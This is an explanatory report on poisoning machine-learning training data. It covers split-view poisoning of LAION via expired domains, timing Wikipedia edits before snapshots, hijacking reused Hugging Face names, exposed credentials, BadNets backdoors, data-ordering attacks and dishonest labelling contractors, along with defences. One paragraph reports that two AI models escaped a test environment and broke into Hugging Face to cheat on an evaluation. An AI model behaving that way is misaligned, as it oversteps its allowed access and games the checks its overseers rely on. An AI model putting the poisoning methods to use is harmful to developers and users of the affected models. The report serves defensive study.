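Controlling some images helps an attacker only if those images can change a model. Earlier experiments had poisoned similar models, but with datasets of 3 million images and an attacker who could also write the captions. Here the dataset was more than 100 times larger and the attacker could not change the captions.

The attack works on CLIP, a type of model that learns which captions go with which images. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a set of labels and picks the closest match. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a certain photograph of a dog as an apple. The attacker cannot rewrite any captions, but can search the public list for captions that mention apples, buy the expired domains that hosted the matching images, and serve the dog photograph from those addresses. The training data then pairs the dog photograph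 with hundreds of different captions about apples.

Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten labels and paired each one with an unrelated image. For each label they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The domains they used for all ten labels would have cost no more than $1,000 in total. They then trained a CLIP model on the whole dataset, and it gave the attacker's label to six of the ten images.

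In a second test, the researchers tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion block harmless pictures. The filter uses CLIP to compare an image with a list of sexual concepts. They put each harmless picture at 1,000 addresses whose entries in LAION-400M carried an "unsafe" tag. The filter wrongly flagged nine out of ten of the harmless pictures.

The samples are small, so six successes in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%. To save money, the researchers ran all twenty attacks in a single training run, which made the total poison rate about 0.005%, although there is no obvious reason why an attack on one picture should help another. A bigger limitation is that each attack used 1,000 copies of the same image. Many developers remove duplicate images before training, which would delete nearly all of the poison unless the attacker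 made the copies different enough to avoid removal.

### A search for real cases

Split-view poisoning had been possible for years and was cheap, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already tried it. If an attacker had bought a domain for this purpose, the domain would have a new owner and its images would differ from the originals.

They first checked CC-3M, for which they had the original images, and looked at every domain with more than ten of them. When they compared images by appearance, just one domain had both traces. A reseller had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image request. An exact file comparison also turned up two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse temporarily and saved the images in a new format.

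LAION-400M was harder to check because the researchers did not have the original images, only CLIP's numerical summaries of them. By August 2022, about 183 million images, or 45% of the dataset, no longer matched their summaries closely. These images were spread over 4.2 million domains. The researchers looked at a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. They found some domains for sale and many that still had their original owners, but nothing malicious.

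The result for CC-3M is fairly convincing. It is weaker for LAION-400M, because an attack could use 1,000 images from just a handful of domains, and the researchers checked only about one in a thousand of the changed domains. The search also ended before the paper made the method widely known. Still, there is no known case of split-view poisoning. Hershkovitz lists "Wikipedia and LAION attacks (2023)" among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning, but these are the studies by Carlini and colleagues, who changed nothing in either dataset.

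### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Vandalism on Wikipedia usually disappears within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a snapshot. But an attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach a page could edit it just before then.

When Carlini and colleagues studied it, the process was easy to predict. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, began to copy the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and published the progress live. Several programs shared the work, each going through its own block of articles in a fixed order, and the whole job took nearly a day. The speed hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. If an article's turn came nine hours after the start last time, it would come about nine hours after the start this time:

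expected time = start of this snapshot + (article's time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

Wikimedia did not publish when it copied each article, but it does publish the time of every edit, so anyone can check which edits a snapshot includes. Wikimedia must have copied an article between the last edit included and the first one left out. Because the programs copied articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrow the gap further. The researchers could reconstruct past copying times to within 27 minutes on average, and most of their predictions for the next snapshot were within about 30 minutes of the reconstructed time.

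They also needed to know how long malicious edits last. Vandalising Wikipedia to find out would have been unethical, so they went through 18 months of past edits and looked for comments that editors typically leave when they undo something. They assumed that each reversal undid the edit immediately before it. About 35% of these reversals came more than 30 minutes after the edit, and 32% more than an hour after.

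An attacker faces a trade-off. An edit that comes too late misses the snapshot, and one that comes too early gives editors time to remove it. Carlini and colleagues wrote the share of edits that end up in the snapshot as

*A*(*a*) = (1/*N*) × the sum over all *N* articles of (1 − *r*) × *s*

Here *a* is how far the attacker shifts every edit from the predicted time. For each article, *r* is the probability that an editor undoes the change before the snapshot reaches it, and *s* is 1 if the edit comes in time and 0 otherwise.

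Suppose an attacker edits four articles. One edit comes too late for the snapshot and counts as 0. The other three are in time and have 40%, 30% and 10% chances of surviving until the snapshot. The expected share of edits captured is (0 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 4, or 20%. If the attacker made every edit half an hour earlier, the late edit might get in, but the other three would be less likely to survive.

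The researchers knew each article's copying time only within a range, so they assumed the worst for the attacker. An edit had to be made by the earliest possible time and survive until the latest. They tried many values of *a*, and the best gave 6.5%.

### What the 6.5% means

The 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues report makes more sense as the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. They describe it as the share of Wikipedia's documents that an attacker could poison, but that would require editing every article within about a day, which they acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans would probably prevent. At a 6.5% chance per edit, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would need about 3,800 edits. That is not far from the roughly 6,300 comments that Graf and colleagues estimate an attacker would have to post for the same number of documents, although their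 figure also accounts for a developer's filters. Thousands of malicious edits to Wikipedia in one day would probably attract attention much sooner than the same number of comments scattered over unrelated blogs.

By one estimate, attackers can poison up to 6–7% of Wikipedia's articles. Hershkovitz misreads this as a share of its tokens, but an edit may change only one sentence in an article.

The estimate is slightly too high because the researchers chose the best value of *a* with hindsight, but it is too low in other ways. It allows one attempt per article, whereas a determined attacker could repeat an edit after an editor removes it. It also covers only edits that somebody eventually reverses. A subtle falsehood that no editor notices will be in the next snapshot regardless of timing, so frontrunning mainly helps attackers whose edits are obviously bad.

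The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The share of edits captured ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the timing is easier to predict. The lowest values may partly reflect the method, because quiet editions have few edits that can narrow down the copying times, which gives the worst-case assumptions more effect on the result. Datasets in other languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do, so a poisoned article would make up more of the training data.

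### Hashes and the images they discard

The standard defence against split-view poisoning is to publish a cryptographic hash of every image along with its address, so that the download program can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. This stops the attack as long as the maintainers computed the hashes before the attacker bought the domain.

Checking hashes also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, because any change to a file changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of CC-3M from 2018, with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, had changed in some way, as happens when a website resizes or crops its pictures or saves them in a new format. A user who checked hashes would lose all of these, although the search for real attacks suggests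 that almost none were malicious.

Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, stay the same when an image changes only slightly. Using them would save most of the resized images, but an attacker who knows about them can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original. Another compromise would be to discard a changed image only if its domain also has a new owner. That would keep most of the data, but it would not help if an attacker broke into a website whose ownership had not changed.

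The paper's reviewers at a security conference objected that the attack worked only where standard integrity checks were missing, and so did not reveal a new kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. They have the better argument, because a well-known defence does not protect people who have a good reason not to use it, such as avoiding the loss of two thirds of a dataset.

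Carlini and colleagues warned all the maintainers, and six datasets now come with hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that sent about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But the check is optional, as are LAION-400M's hashes, because, as the researchers put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

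Publishing hashes also achieves nothing if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, have long included them, but neither has an official download program. The researchers found that only one of the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset could verify the hashes.

A more thorough solution is for a dataset's maintainers to host the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image dataset whose maintainers do this, which is possible because they understand the pictures to be in the public domain. Hosting the images stops outsiders from swapping one by taking over its original address. It also spares museums, libraries and other original hosts from having to serve the same files to every new user. But most pictures on the web are under copyright, so a dataset of this kind cannot replace LAION.

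### Shuffling or delaying a snapshot

Hashes cannot stop frontrunning, because the malicious text is already in the snapshot when Wikimedia publishes it. Carlini and colleagues suggest two changes to the timing instead.

The first is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker then can't predict when an article will be copied, so the malicious edit has to survive much longer. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism on the English Wikipedia. If the snapshot took 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have about a 10% chance of being present when its article was copied, so the researchers estimate that random order would protect 89.5% of articles.

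The remaining 10% is higher than the 6.5% estimate for the predictable order because the 6.5% comes from worst-case assumptions, while the 10% is a simple average that a few very long-lasting edits pull upwards. A fairer comparison for the 10% is the 32% of reversals that take more than an hour, since an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copying. On that rough basis, random order would cut the attacker's success by two thirds.

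The second change is to wait before publishing. Wikimedia could copy an article, hold it for a day, and then apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. About 50% of reversals happen within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share of vandalism that survives would fall from 50% to 10%. Users would get the snapshot a day later, which hardly matters for training. Deciding whom to trust is harder, because an attacker who could submit "corrections" could use the waiting period to remove true statements. Neither change helps much with articles that nobody watches, or with false statements that look plausible.

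Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since deprecated the old snapshots and directs users to a new set of exports, so the 6.5% figure describes the old system. According to a developer's notes on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker, the new exports run on the 1st and 15th of each month to keep to the old system's schedule, so an attacker can still predict the day. It is less clear whether the hour matters, because the new exports read from a stored table of page contents. If that table updates with every edit and the export copies it all at once, the attacker needs to know only one time for the whole encyclopedia. If editors' corrections reach the table before the export reads it, the attack becomes harder.

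### Official advice

The most detailed government advice is *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and its recommendations are not legally binding.

For lists of addresses, the agencies advise curators to publish a hash of every item, revisit the addresses periodically, and remove or flag anything that has changed. Users should check the hashes and discard whatever does not match. For snapshots, the agencies recommend the two changes in timing that Carlini and colleagues proposed, and tell users to rely only on snapshots that a trusted party has verified. They also suggest that buyers ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify formally that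 their products contain no known compromised data.

Much of this would take a lot of work. A curator who followed the advice for LAION-400M would have had to deal with 183 million changed images within a year of its release. The certificate takes little work, but it covers only known problems, so it would not cover a split-view attack that had succeeded undetected.

Web crawls are harder to protect because there is no original version to hash and no editor to undo malicious changes. The agencies, again following Carlini and colleagues, recommend relying on consensus. A developer might, for example, trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. This may work for images, but it could backfire for text. The Pravda network publishes the same articles on well over a hundred domains, so a filter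 that only counted websites would favour its stories over a careful report in one newspaper. The filter would have to identify which sites are independent of each other, which is difficult. The agencies say that organisations without the resources to check their data should not use web crawls until better safeguards exist.

### Reused names on hosting sites

Many developers download complete datasets from a hosting site instead of using lists of web addresses. The largest such site for machine learning is Hugging Face, where the address of each dataset or model consists of an account name and a title. Hosting removes the problem of expired domains but creates a similar one with expired account names.

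When an organisation changes its name on Hugging Face, the site redirects requests from the old name to the new one so that existing programs keep working. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* reports that another user could then register the old name. The redirect stops, and programs that still use the old name download whatever the new owner has put there. The researchers first tried this on their own account. They then used archived copies of the site to look for accounts that had changed their names, and found tens that could be taken over. They managed to register one of the old names, which had belonged to an organisation whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

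Hugging Face said it already had a mechanism to protect popular names, but the mechanism had failed to protect this one, and staff blocked the name by hand after the report. GitHub, the main hosting site for software, permanently retires the old address of a public project if people copied it more than 100 times in the week before the account changed its name, according to its *Username reference*. A dataset that only a few laboratories use would not reach that threshold, though it might matter a great deal to them.

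Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that deleted accounts cause the same problem. If the owner deletes an account, programs that depend on it fail, and their users will probably notice. If the owner transfers everything to a new account and then deletes the old one, the redirect keeps the programs running, so nobody has a reason to update the name. An attacker who later registers the old name can replace the files without interrupting the programs. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

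They also found such names in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They registered one name from each, uploaded models with hidden code, and gained access to the machines that ran them. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose owners have disappeared. Saraf and Balassiano say the risk remains for anyone who downloads by name alone.

Both teams' takeovers involved models rather than datasets, so they did not demonstrate data poisoning. Legit Security notes that the same technique works for datasets, and a developer who trained on a replaced dataset would be a victim of data poisoning. This risk is inferred from the closely related tests on models, and no such attack on a dataset is known.

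The defence has much smaller drawbacks here than it does for lists of images. A user can request a specific version of a dataset by its identifier. If someone else has taken over the name, that version is missing and the download fails. The user has to choose a new version to get the real owner's corrections, but does not lose any data. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that organisations check anything important and then keep their own copy.

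In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attack began with an uploaded dataset that ran malicious code on one of the company's machines when the site processed it. The intruder gained access to some internal datasets and collected passwords and keys for cloud services. The attack didn't require a model to learn anything from the dataset. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public dataset or model, but someone with the right stolen keys could change training data without buying a domain or waiting for a snapshot.

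## Tampering in cloud storage, on rented GPUs and in transit

After collecting and checking a dataset, a developer usually has to put it on someone else's machines. An intruder who can change the files there has an easier job than someone who plants comments on web pages, because the data has already been crawled and filtered. Security researchers have found many badly protected storage and computing systems, and criminals have broken into some of them. There is no publicly documented case of an intruder changing training data this way.

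### A rented training run, step by step

Suppose a start-up rents GPUs to train a model that spots fractures in X-rays. It uploads 100,000 labelled images to a bucket, a storage folder in the cloud provider's data centre. A program called the data loader reads the images, shuffles them and groups them into batches of 32. Each batch goes to a GPU, which adjusts the model's weights a little. From time to time the training program saves the weights to the bucket, and the last saved copy is the finished model.

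| Who | What they need | What they could do to the data | What they could do to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider, or a dishonest employee | Nothing beyond their existing control of the machines | Change any image, label or batch | Change the training settings or the weights |
| Another customer of the provider (a tenant) | A flaw in the barriers between customers | Change whatever the flaw exposes | The same |
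| A thief of the start-up's credentials | A password, key or access token | Change any file the credentials can write to, and the batches too if they can alter the training program | Replace the saved weights, if the credentials allow it |

Changes in the last column are model poisoning, as are attacks in which a tenant causes memory faults that alter the weights.

The cloud provider has the most power to tamper with training data but would risk its whole business by doing so. A malicious tenant would first have to get past the provider's security. Tests by security companies suggest that this is difficult but possible. For instance, Saraf and Balassiano got their own code running on machines in two large cloud services, although they did not touch any training data. Someone who steals a customer's credentials does not need to break the provider's security, because the credentials give them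 the same access as the customer.

### BadNets and the untrusted trainer

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who outsources all of the training and can check only the finished model's accuracy on examples the customer kept private. The trainer can alter the data, change the training settings or set the weights by hand, as long as that accuracy reaches the customer's target.

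The researchers mostly altered the data. Working first with images of handwritten digits, they copied some of the training images, lit up one pixel or a small pattern in the corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and added them to the training set. In one version, the trigger made the model read one digit as another, and they tried all 90 combinations. The poisoned models' error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above a normal model's, and the trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time. In a harder version, the trigger made the model read every digit as the next one up. This worked more than 99% of the time, and the error on clean images fell from 0.50% to 0.48%. A customer who checked only the accuracy would have had no reason to reject these models.

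Gu and colleagues then poisoned three models that recognise US traffic signs. The trigger for each was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The models classified 90–94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87–90%, compared with 90% for a normal model. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and one of the models labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

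However, a customer who checked accuracy separately for each type of sign might have become suspicious, because accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 88% for the normal model but only 76–85% for the poisoned ones.

The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained a poisoned model on Swedish signs. The retrained model's accuracy was 75% on clean signs and 62% on signs with the trigger, while an unpoisoned model scored 73% and 70%. The larger drop of 25% in the paper's summary comes from a version in which the researchers also multiplied some of the weights by 20, which is model poisoning.

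An intruder who can only write to a storage bucket is weaker than this trainer, because the intruder cannot change the training settings. Gu and colleagues had to adjust those settings in some of the digit tests before the model would learn from the poisoned data. They also describe poisoning 10% of the training images as a low rate. Someone posting comments on the web could not poison that much of the data, but someone who can overwrite the whole dataset could.

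### Exposed storage and stolen credentials

In July 2020, Microsoft researchers published a link on GitHub to let others download their image-recognition models. The link contained an access token, which works like a password. According to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the security company Wiz, the token opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files, and allowed anyone to read, overwrite or delete files. It was due to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to 2051. Wiz found the token in June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later.

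Microsoft (2023) admitted that its scanner had flagged the link earlier, but that the finding had been marked as a false alarm. It concluded that customers had not been at risk. Neither company says whether anyone changed a file in the three years the link was public. It may be impossible to find out, because Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, logs individual requests only if the account's owner turns logging on. A more direct danger than data poisoning was that the model files were in a format that can carry executable code, so an attacker could have used them to take over the computers of people who downloaded them.

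Later that year, the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens that developers had left in public code. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports 1,681 working tokens, 655 of which let the holder change files. Some gave write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a ready-made opportunity for data poisoning, since one overwritten file would have reached every later user of the dataset. The only change Lanyado describes is an empty test project that the researchers created in Meta's account to prove they could. Many of the affected organisations revoked their tokens on the day they learned of the exposure. Lanyado does not say whether anyone else had found the tokens first.

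Criminals have broken into clusters running Ray, open-source software that spreads a computing job over many machines. Anyone who can reach a Ray cluster's control page can run programs on the cluster without a password. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considers this part of the design and tells users to keep their clusters off the open internet, but many users did not. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes break-ins that began in September 2023 or earlier. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

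These intruders had enough access to change data while a model was training on it, and Oligo Security warned that they could infect models this way. But it only saw them mine cryptocurrency on the GPUs and steal passwords and keys. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. By then more than 200,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand, although some were decoys. These attackers also mined cryptocurrency, using only about 60% of a machine's processors so that its owner would be less likely to notice. They kept one connection open for 22 hours. Neither report mentions altered training data, which a miner would have no reason to touch. But someone who wanted to poison a model would need the same access and ability to stay hidden.

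*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that two of OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, having escaped from a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face found no tampering with public datasets, which fits that motive, since the models were looking for answers and had no need to change anything. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later determined that the only customer content the models accessed was solutions to cybersecurity challenges, in five datasets.

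Stolen credentials can help a poisoner even if they only allow reading. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a fictional scenario, set in 2028, in which spies steal the passwords of engineers at an AI company, study its data filters, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned text that will pass the filters. Someone who posts comments on the web could similarly use a break-in to learn which comments a developer's filters remove, without changing any files.

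### Harm from genuine data in the wrong order

An intruder in the data loader can damage a model without altering any example. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed this by changing only how a model received its training data. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method. It takes one batch of examples at a time and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce its error on that batch. It relies on each batch being a random sample, so that the adjustments reduce error across the whole training set on average.

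The order of training examples matters because each training step starts from where the last one ended. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and two training examples. Example A pulls the weight towards 10, example B pulls it towards 0, and each step moves it halfway there. If A comes first, the weight goes to 5 and then back to 2.5, but if B comes first, it stays at 0 and then goes to 5.

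For a real model, the weights after one pass through the data are approximately

starting weights − *η* × (sum of all the batches' gradients) + *η*² × (a term that depends on the order)

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and a batch's gradient is the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest. The first sum is the same whatever order the batches come in. Since *η* is usually small, *η*² is much smaller, and the effects of the last term do little harm when the order is random. An attacker tries to order the batches so that these effects add up.

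The attacker in Shumailov and colleagues' work cannot see the model. During the first pass through the data, the attacker only observes the batches and uses them to train a smaller stand-in model. After that, the attacker sorts the data by how badly the stand-in does on it, for example from easiest to hardest.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, on which a normal model reached 90.5% accuracy. When the attacker kept the batches from the first pass and changed only their order, accuracy fell to about 79%. Sorting individual images into new batches did far more damage. The model's accuracy then peaked at 26–31% during the first pass, before the attack had started, and afterwards it did little better than guessing. On a news-classification task, changing the order of the batches had almost no effect, but sorting individual articles into new batches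 lowered accuracy by 2 to 34 percentage points.

Many training programs draw new random batches for each pass through the data, which limits the damage from an attacker who can only reorder whole batches. When the researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by less than two points. Drawing new batches does not help against an attacker who can also choose what goes into each batch.

A developer would soon notice a model that does no better than guessing, so these attacks mainly waste expensive computing time. A backdoor is harder to notice. To plant one, the attacker works out how a batch of images with the trigger and false labels would change the weights. The attacker then looks for a batch of genuine, correctly labelled images that would change them in nearly the same way. In the tests, picking the best of 300 random batches was good enough. With a conspicuous trigger and an attacker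 who could see the model, the attack success rate was 91%, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoned images. An attacker with only a stand-in managed 68% at best, and a trigger made of white lines never got above 34%. (This version does slightly more than reorder the data, because it uses some images more often than others.)

A hash of the dataset cannot reveal any of this, since every file is intact. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. A developer could, for instance, record the random number generator's seed, recompute the order the loader should have used, and compare it with a log of the batches the GPU received.

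The attacker could hide in the operating system, the disk, the storage software or the data loader, and different companies may control these. But the researchers tested small models that saw the same data 50 to 200 times. Large language models usually see most of their text once or a few times, so an attacker who spends the first pass watching would have little left to rearrange. The attacker could avoid this problem by reading the stored data in advance. They would also need enough computing power to train a substitute model alongside the real one. There is no known case of a data-ordering attack outside the laboratory.

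### Swapping a file on its way

Suppose the start-up downloads a 40-gigabyte archive of labelled X-rays from a university. In a man-in-the-middle substitution, the attacker would try to swap the archive in transit for a copy in which some of the fractures are labelled "healthy".

The attacker needs to control something on the route, such as a router or a Wi-Fi network. The connection also has to be unencrypted, or the download program has to accept a connection without checking the server's identity. An encrypted web connection lets the program confirm that it is connected to the university's server and detect any change to the data on the way. But if an intruder has already replaced the archive on the server, the encrypted connection will deliver the poisoned copy intact.

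An independently obtained hash covers that gap. There are four cases:

| The start-up's precautions | Attacker on the network | Attacker in control of the university's server |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption, no independent hash | Swap succeeds | Swap succeeds |
| Encryption only | Swap fails | Swap succeeds |
| Independent hash only | Start-up detects the swap | Start-up detects the swap |
| Encryption and independent hash | Swap fails | Start-up detects the swap |

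It is important that the hash come from an independent source. Many sites show a file's hash next to the download link, so an intruder on the server can replace the archive and then replace the hash with that of the poisoned copy. The start-up's check then succeeds because the file and the hash match. Without encryption, an attacker on the network can also change the hash on the page in transit. A hash printed in the paper that introduced the dataset would be safer, as would one from a colleague who downloaded the archive a year ago.

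Someone also has to check the hash. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection of trained models at the time. Its download program checked hashes, but users could also download files by hand, and 22 entries had no hash. One popular model's published hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The researchers think the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, so this was probably not an attack. But a real substitution might have gone unnoticed just as easily.

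These were models, and there is no known case of anyone substituting training data on its way to a developer. Large hosting sites and cloud services now routinely encrypt downloads, so stolen credentials are probably the bigger danger, since encryption doesn't stop someone who logs in with them.

### Permissions, signatures and attested hardware

Limiting permissions is the easiest defence and would have prevented most of the possible harm in the Microsoft case. Microsoft advises customers to restrict a shared link to the files the recipient needs, make it read-only where that is enough, and set it to expire within an hour. Its own researchers' link gave full control over a whole account and was valid for another 28 years. Wiz also recommends keeping public files in a separate account from private ones. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (Girhepuje, Verma and Raina, 2024) lists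 role-based access, which ties each person's permissions to their job, among the defences against data poisoning.

A training job needs to read the dataset but rarely needs to change it. If the start-up gave its GPU cluster read-only access to the X-rays, an intruder on the cluster could not overwrite the stored copy. The intruder could still alter batches after the loader read them, but the altered batches would disappear when the job ended, and the start-up could retrain on clean data.

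Signatures make hashes more practical. The publisher signs the dataset's hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Users need to get the public key from a trustworthy source only once, whereas without signatures they would need a hash from an independent source for every new version. Gu and colleagues recommended signatures for models in 2017. A signature shows who approved the data but not whether the data is clean, and anyone who steals the private key can sign poisoned data. The signature also stops matching as soon as the developer filters or reformats the files. The developer then has to sign the result of each step, and if an intruder changes the data before the next signature, the developer will sign the poisoned data.

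An intruder who controls the rented machine can alter the program that verifies the signature so that it always reports success. Attested hardware is meant to prevent this. The processor contains a secret key from the factory and runs the customer's program in a protected area that the provider's software cannot read or change. It computes a hash of the program and signs the hash with the key. The customer checks the processor's signature before sending any data, and so knows which program is running.

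If the protected program includes the data loader and checks the hash of every file it reads, it protects against both altered files and data-ordering attacks. Neither a dishonest employee nor another tenant could interfere without breaking into the processor, though the provider is in the best position to try that because it has physical possession of the machine. A large run also needs the same protection on every GPU and on the connections between them. Attestation does not help if a thief uses the customer's stolen credentials to submit a different dataset with a matching hash.

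Banerjee and Aarne think the security of AI infrastructure is significantly underdeveloped, as are the other defences they review, and they do not expect market incentives alone to fix it. They want US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' systems by trying to break in. They also call for records of where training data came from and for logs that an intruder cannot edit. Such a log could have shown whether anyone changed the files in Microsoft's storage account, though it would not have kept anyone out.

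## Poisoning by labelling contractors

Permissions, signatures and attested hardware keep intruders away from training data, but they do not stop a dishonest contractor, because creating the data is the contractor's job. Researchers have altered datasets themselves to test what such a contractor could do to a model. Criminals have also broken into a large labelling firm, though the reports describe theft rather than altered data.

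### From the developer to the worker

A developer that needs people to label images or rate answers can buy the work from a vendor, which finds the workers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor, a large vendor, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also wants Chinese AI developers as clients. A dishonest worker or an intruder at such a vendor could therefore poison the data of several competing developers.

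凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes the work from a worker's perspective. A writer who goes by Katya answered a recruiter's advertisement, which led her to Mercor. After an AI system interviewed her, she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

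Nobody told Katya whose model she was training, and managers spoke only of "the client". The vendor cancelled the project within days and then offered her another, which involved rating real users' conversations with a chatbot. The introductory meeting started 45 minutes after she signed.

This secrecy makes it harder for a lone worker to target a particular company. But the developer receives only the finished data and whatever the vendor reports about the people who made it. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) note in *PoisonBench* that a model's owner usually lacks a full record of how its preference data came about.

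### Three ways to poison paid work

The simplest way for a contractor to poison a dataset is to flip a label. For example, a worker who labels X-rays could mark a broken wrist as healthy, and the model would then train on the false label.

A worker who writes answers can poison these demonstrations, for example by recommending the same brand in every answer about laptops. The answers can be well written and mostly accurate, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time may see nothing wrong.

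A worker who compares answers can skew preference data by choosing the worse one. This requires no writing, and it is easy to excuse because honest people often disagree about which answer is better.

insidejob's *Data*, a copy of an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attacks, names outside labelling services as a place where an attacker could change labels. The entry says attackers have used the technique in practice, but it covers every way of compromising an AI project's data, so this is not evidence of a real case at a labelling firm. Hershkovitz goes further and suggests that intelligence services could place their own people inside contractors, which is an argument about what is possible.

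### What a majority vote buys

A common-sense defence is to give each item to several workers and use the majority's label. Suppose a share *q* of workers collude to give the same wrong label, honest workers never make mistakes, and the developer assigns *n* workers to each item at random, where *n* is odd. The chance of a wrong majority is

*P* = sum over all *k* > *n*/2 of C(*n*, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

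Here *k* is the number of colluders on the item, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* workers out of *n*. If 10% of workers collude and three label each item, the result is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With five workers per item, it is 0.9%. For 100,000 X-rays, that means about 2,800 wrong labels with three workers or 860 with five, instead of 10,000 with one, but the developer pays for three or five times as much work.

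Honest mistakes make the vote less effective, because a colluder then needs only one careless colleague to win. The effect is large even if honest workers are wrong just 10% of the time:

| Workers per item | Wrong labels, honest workers always right | Wrong labels, honest workers wrong 10% of the time | Wrong labels, vendor chooses who works on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 9.5% | up to 15% |
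| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | up to 17% |

The last column again assumes that honest workers are always right, but no longer assumes that workers are assigned at random. A dishonest manager at the vendor could put exactly two colluders on an item with three workers, since a third colluder would be wasted. Colluders cast 0.3 votes per item on average and need two to win, so they can decide 15% of the items. With five workers, they cast 0.5 votes per item and need three, so they can decide about 17%, which makes the larger panel slightly worse than the smaller one.

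Voting offers no protection if the whole vendor is compromised. All three or five workers can give the same wrong label, or an intruder can change the result after they have voted. The formula multiplies probabilities on the assumption that workers are dishonest independently of one another, which is false when they share an employer.

A developer could instead buy one vote from each of three vendors, so that a single compromised vendor is always in the minority. The developer would have to make sure the vendors did not pass the work to the same subcontractor. Even then, voting only works for labels and ratings, because people who write answers to the same question will write different ones, and there will be no majority.

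### What hidden test questions catch

A developer can also mix in test items whose correct answers it knows, and drop workers who get them wrong. If a worker flips a share *f* of all labels at random, the chance of passing all *m* test items is (1 − *f*)ᵐ. With 20 items, someone who flips 10% of labels has a 12% chance of passing, and someone who flips 1% has an 82% chance. The test is therefore good at finding careless or greedy workers, although a strict pass mark will also remove honest workers who make one mistake.

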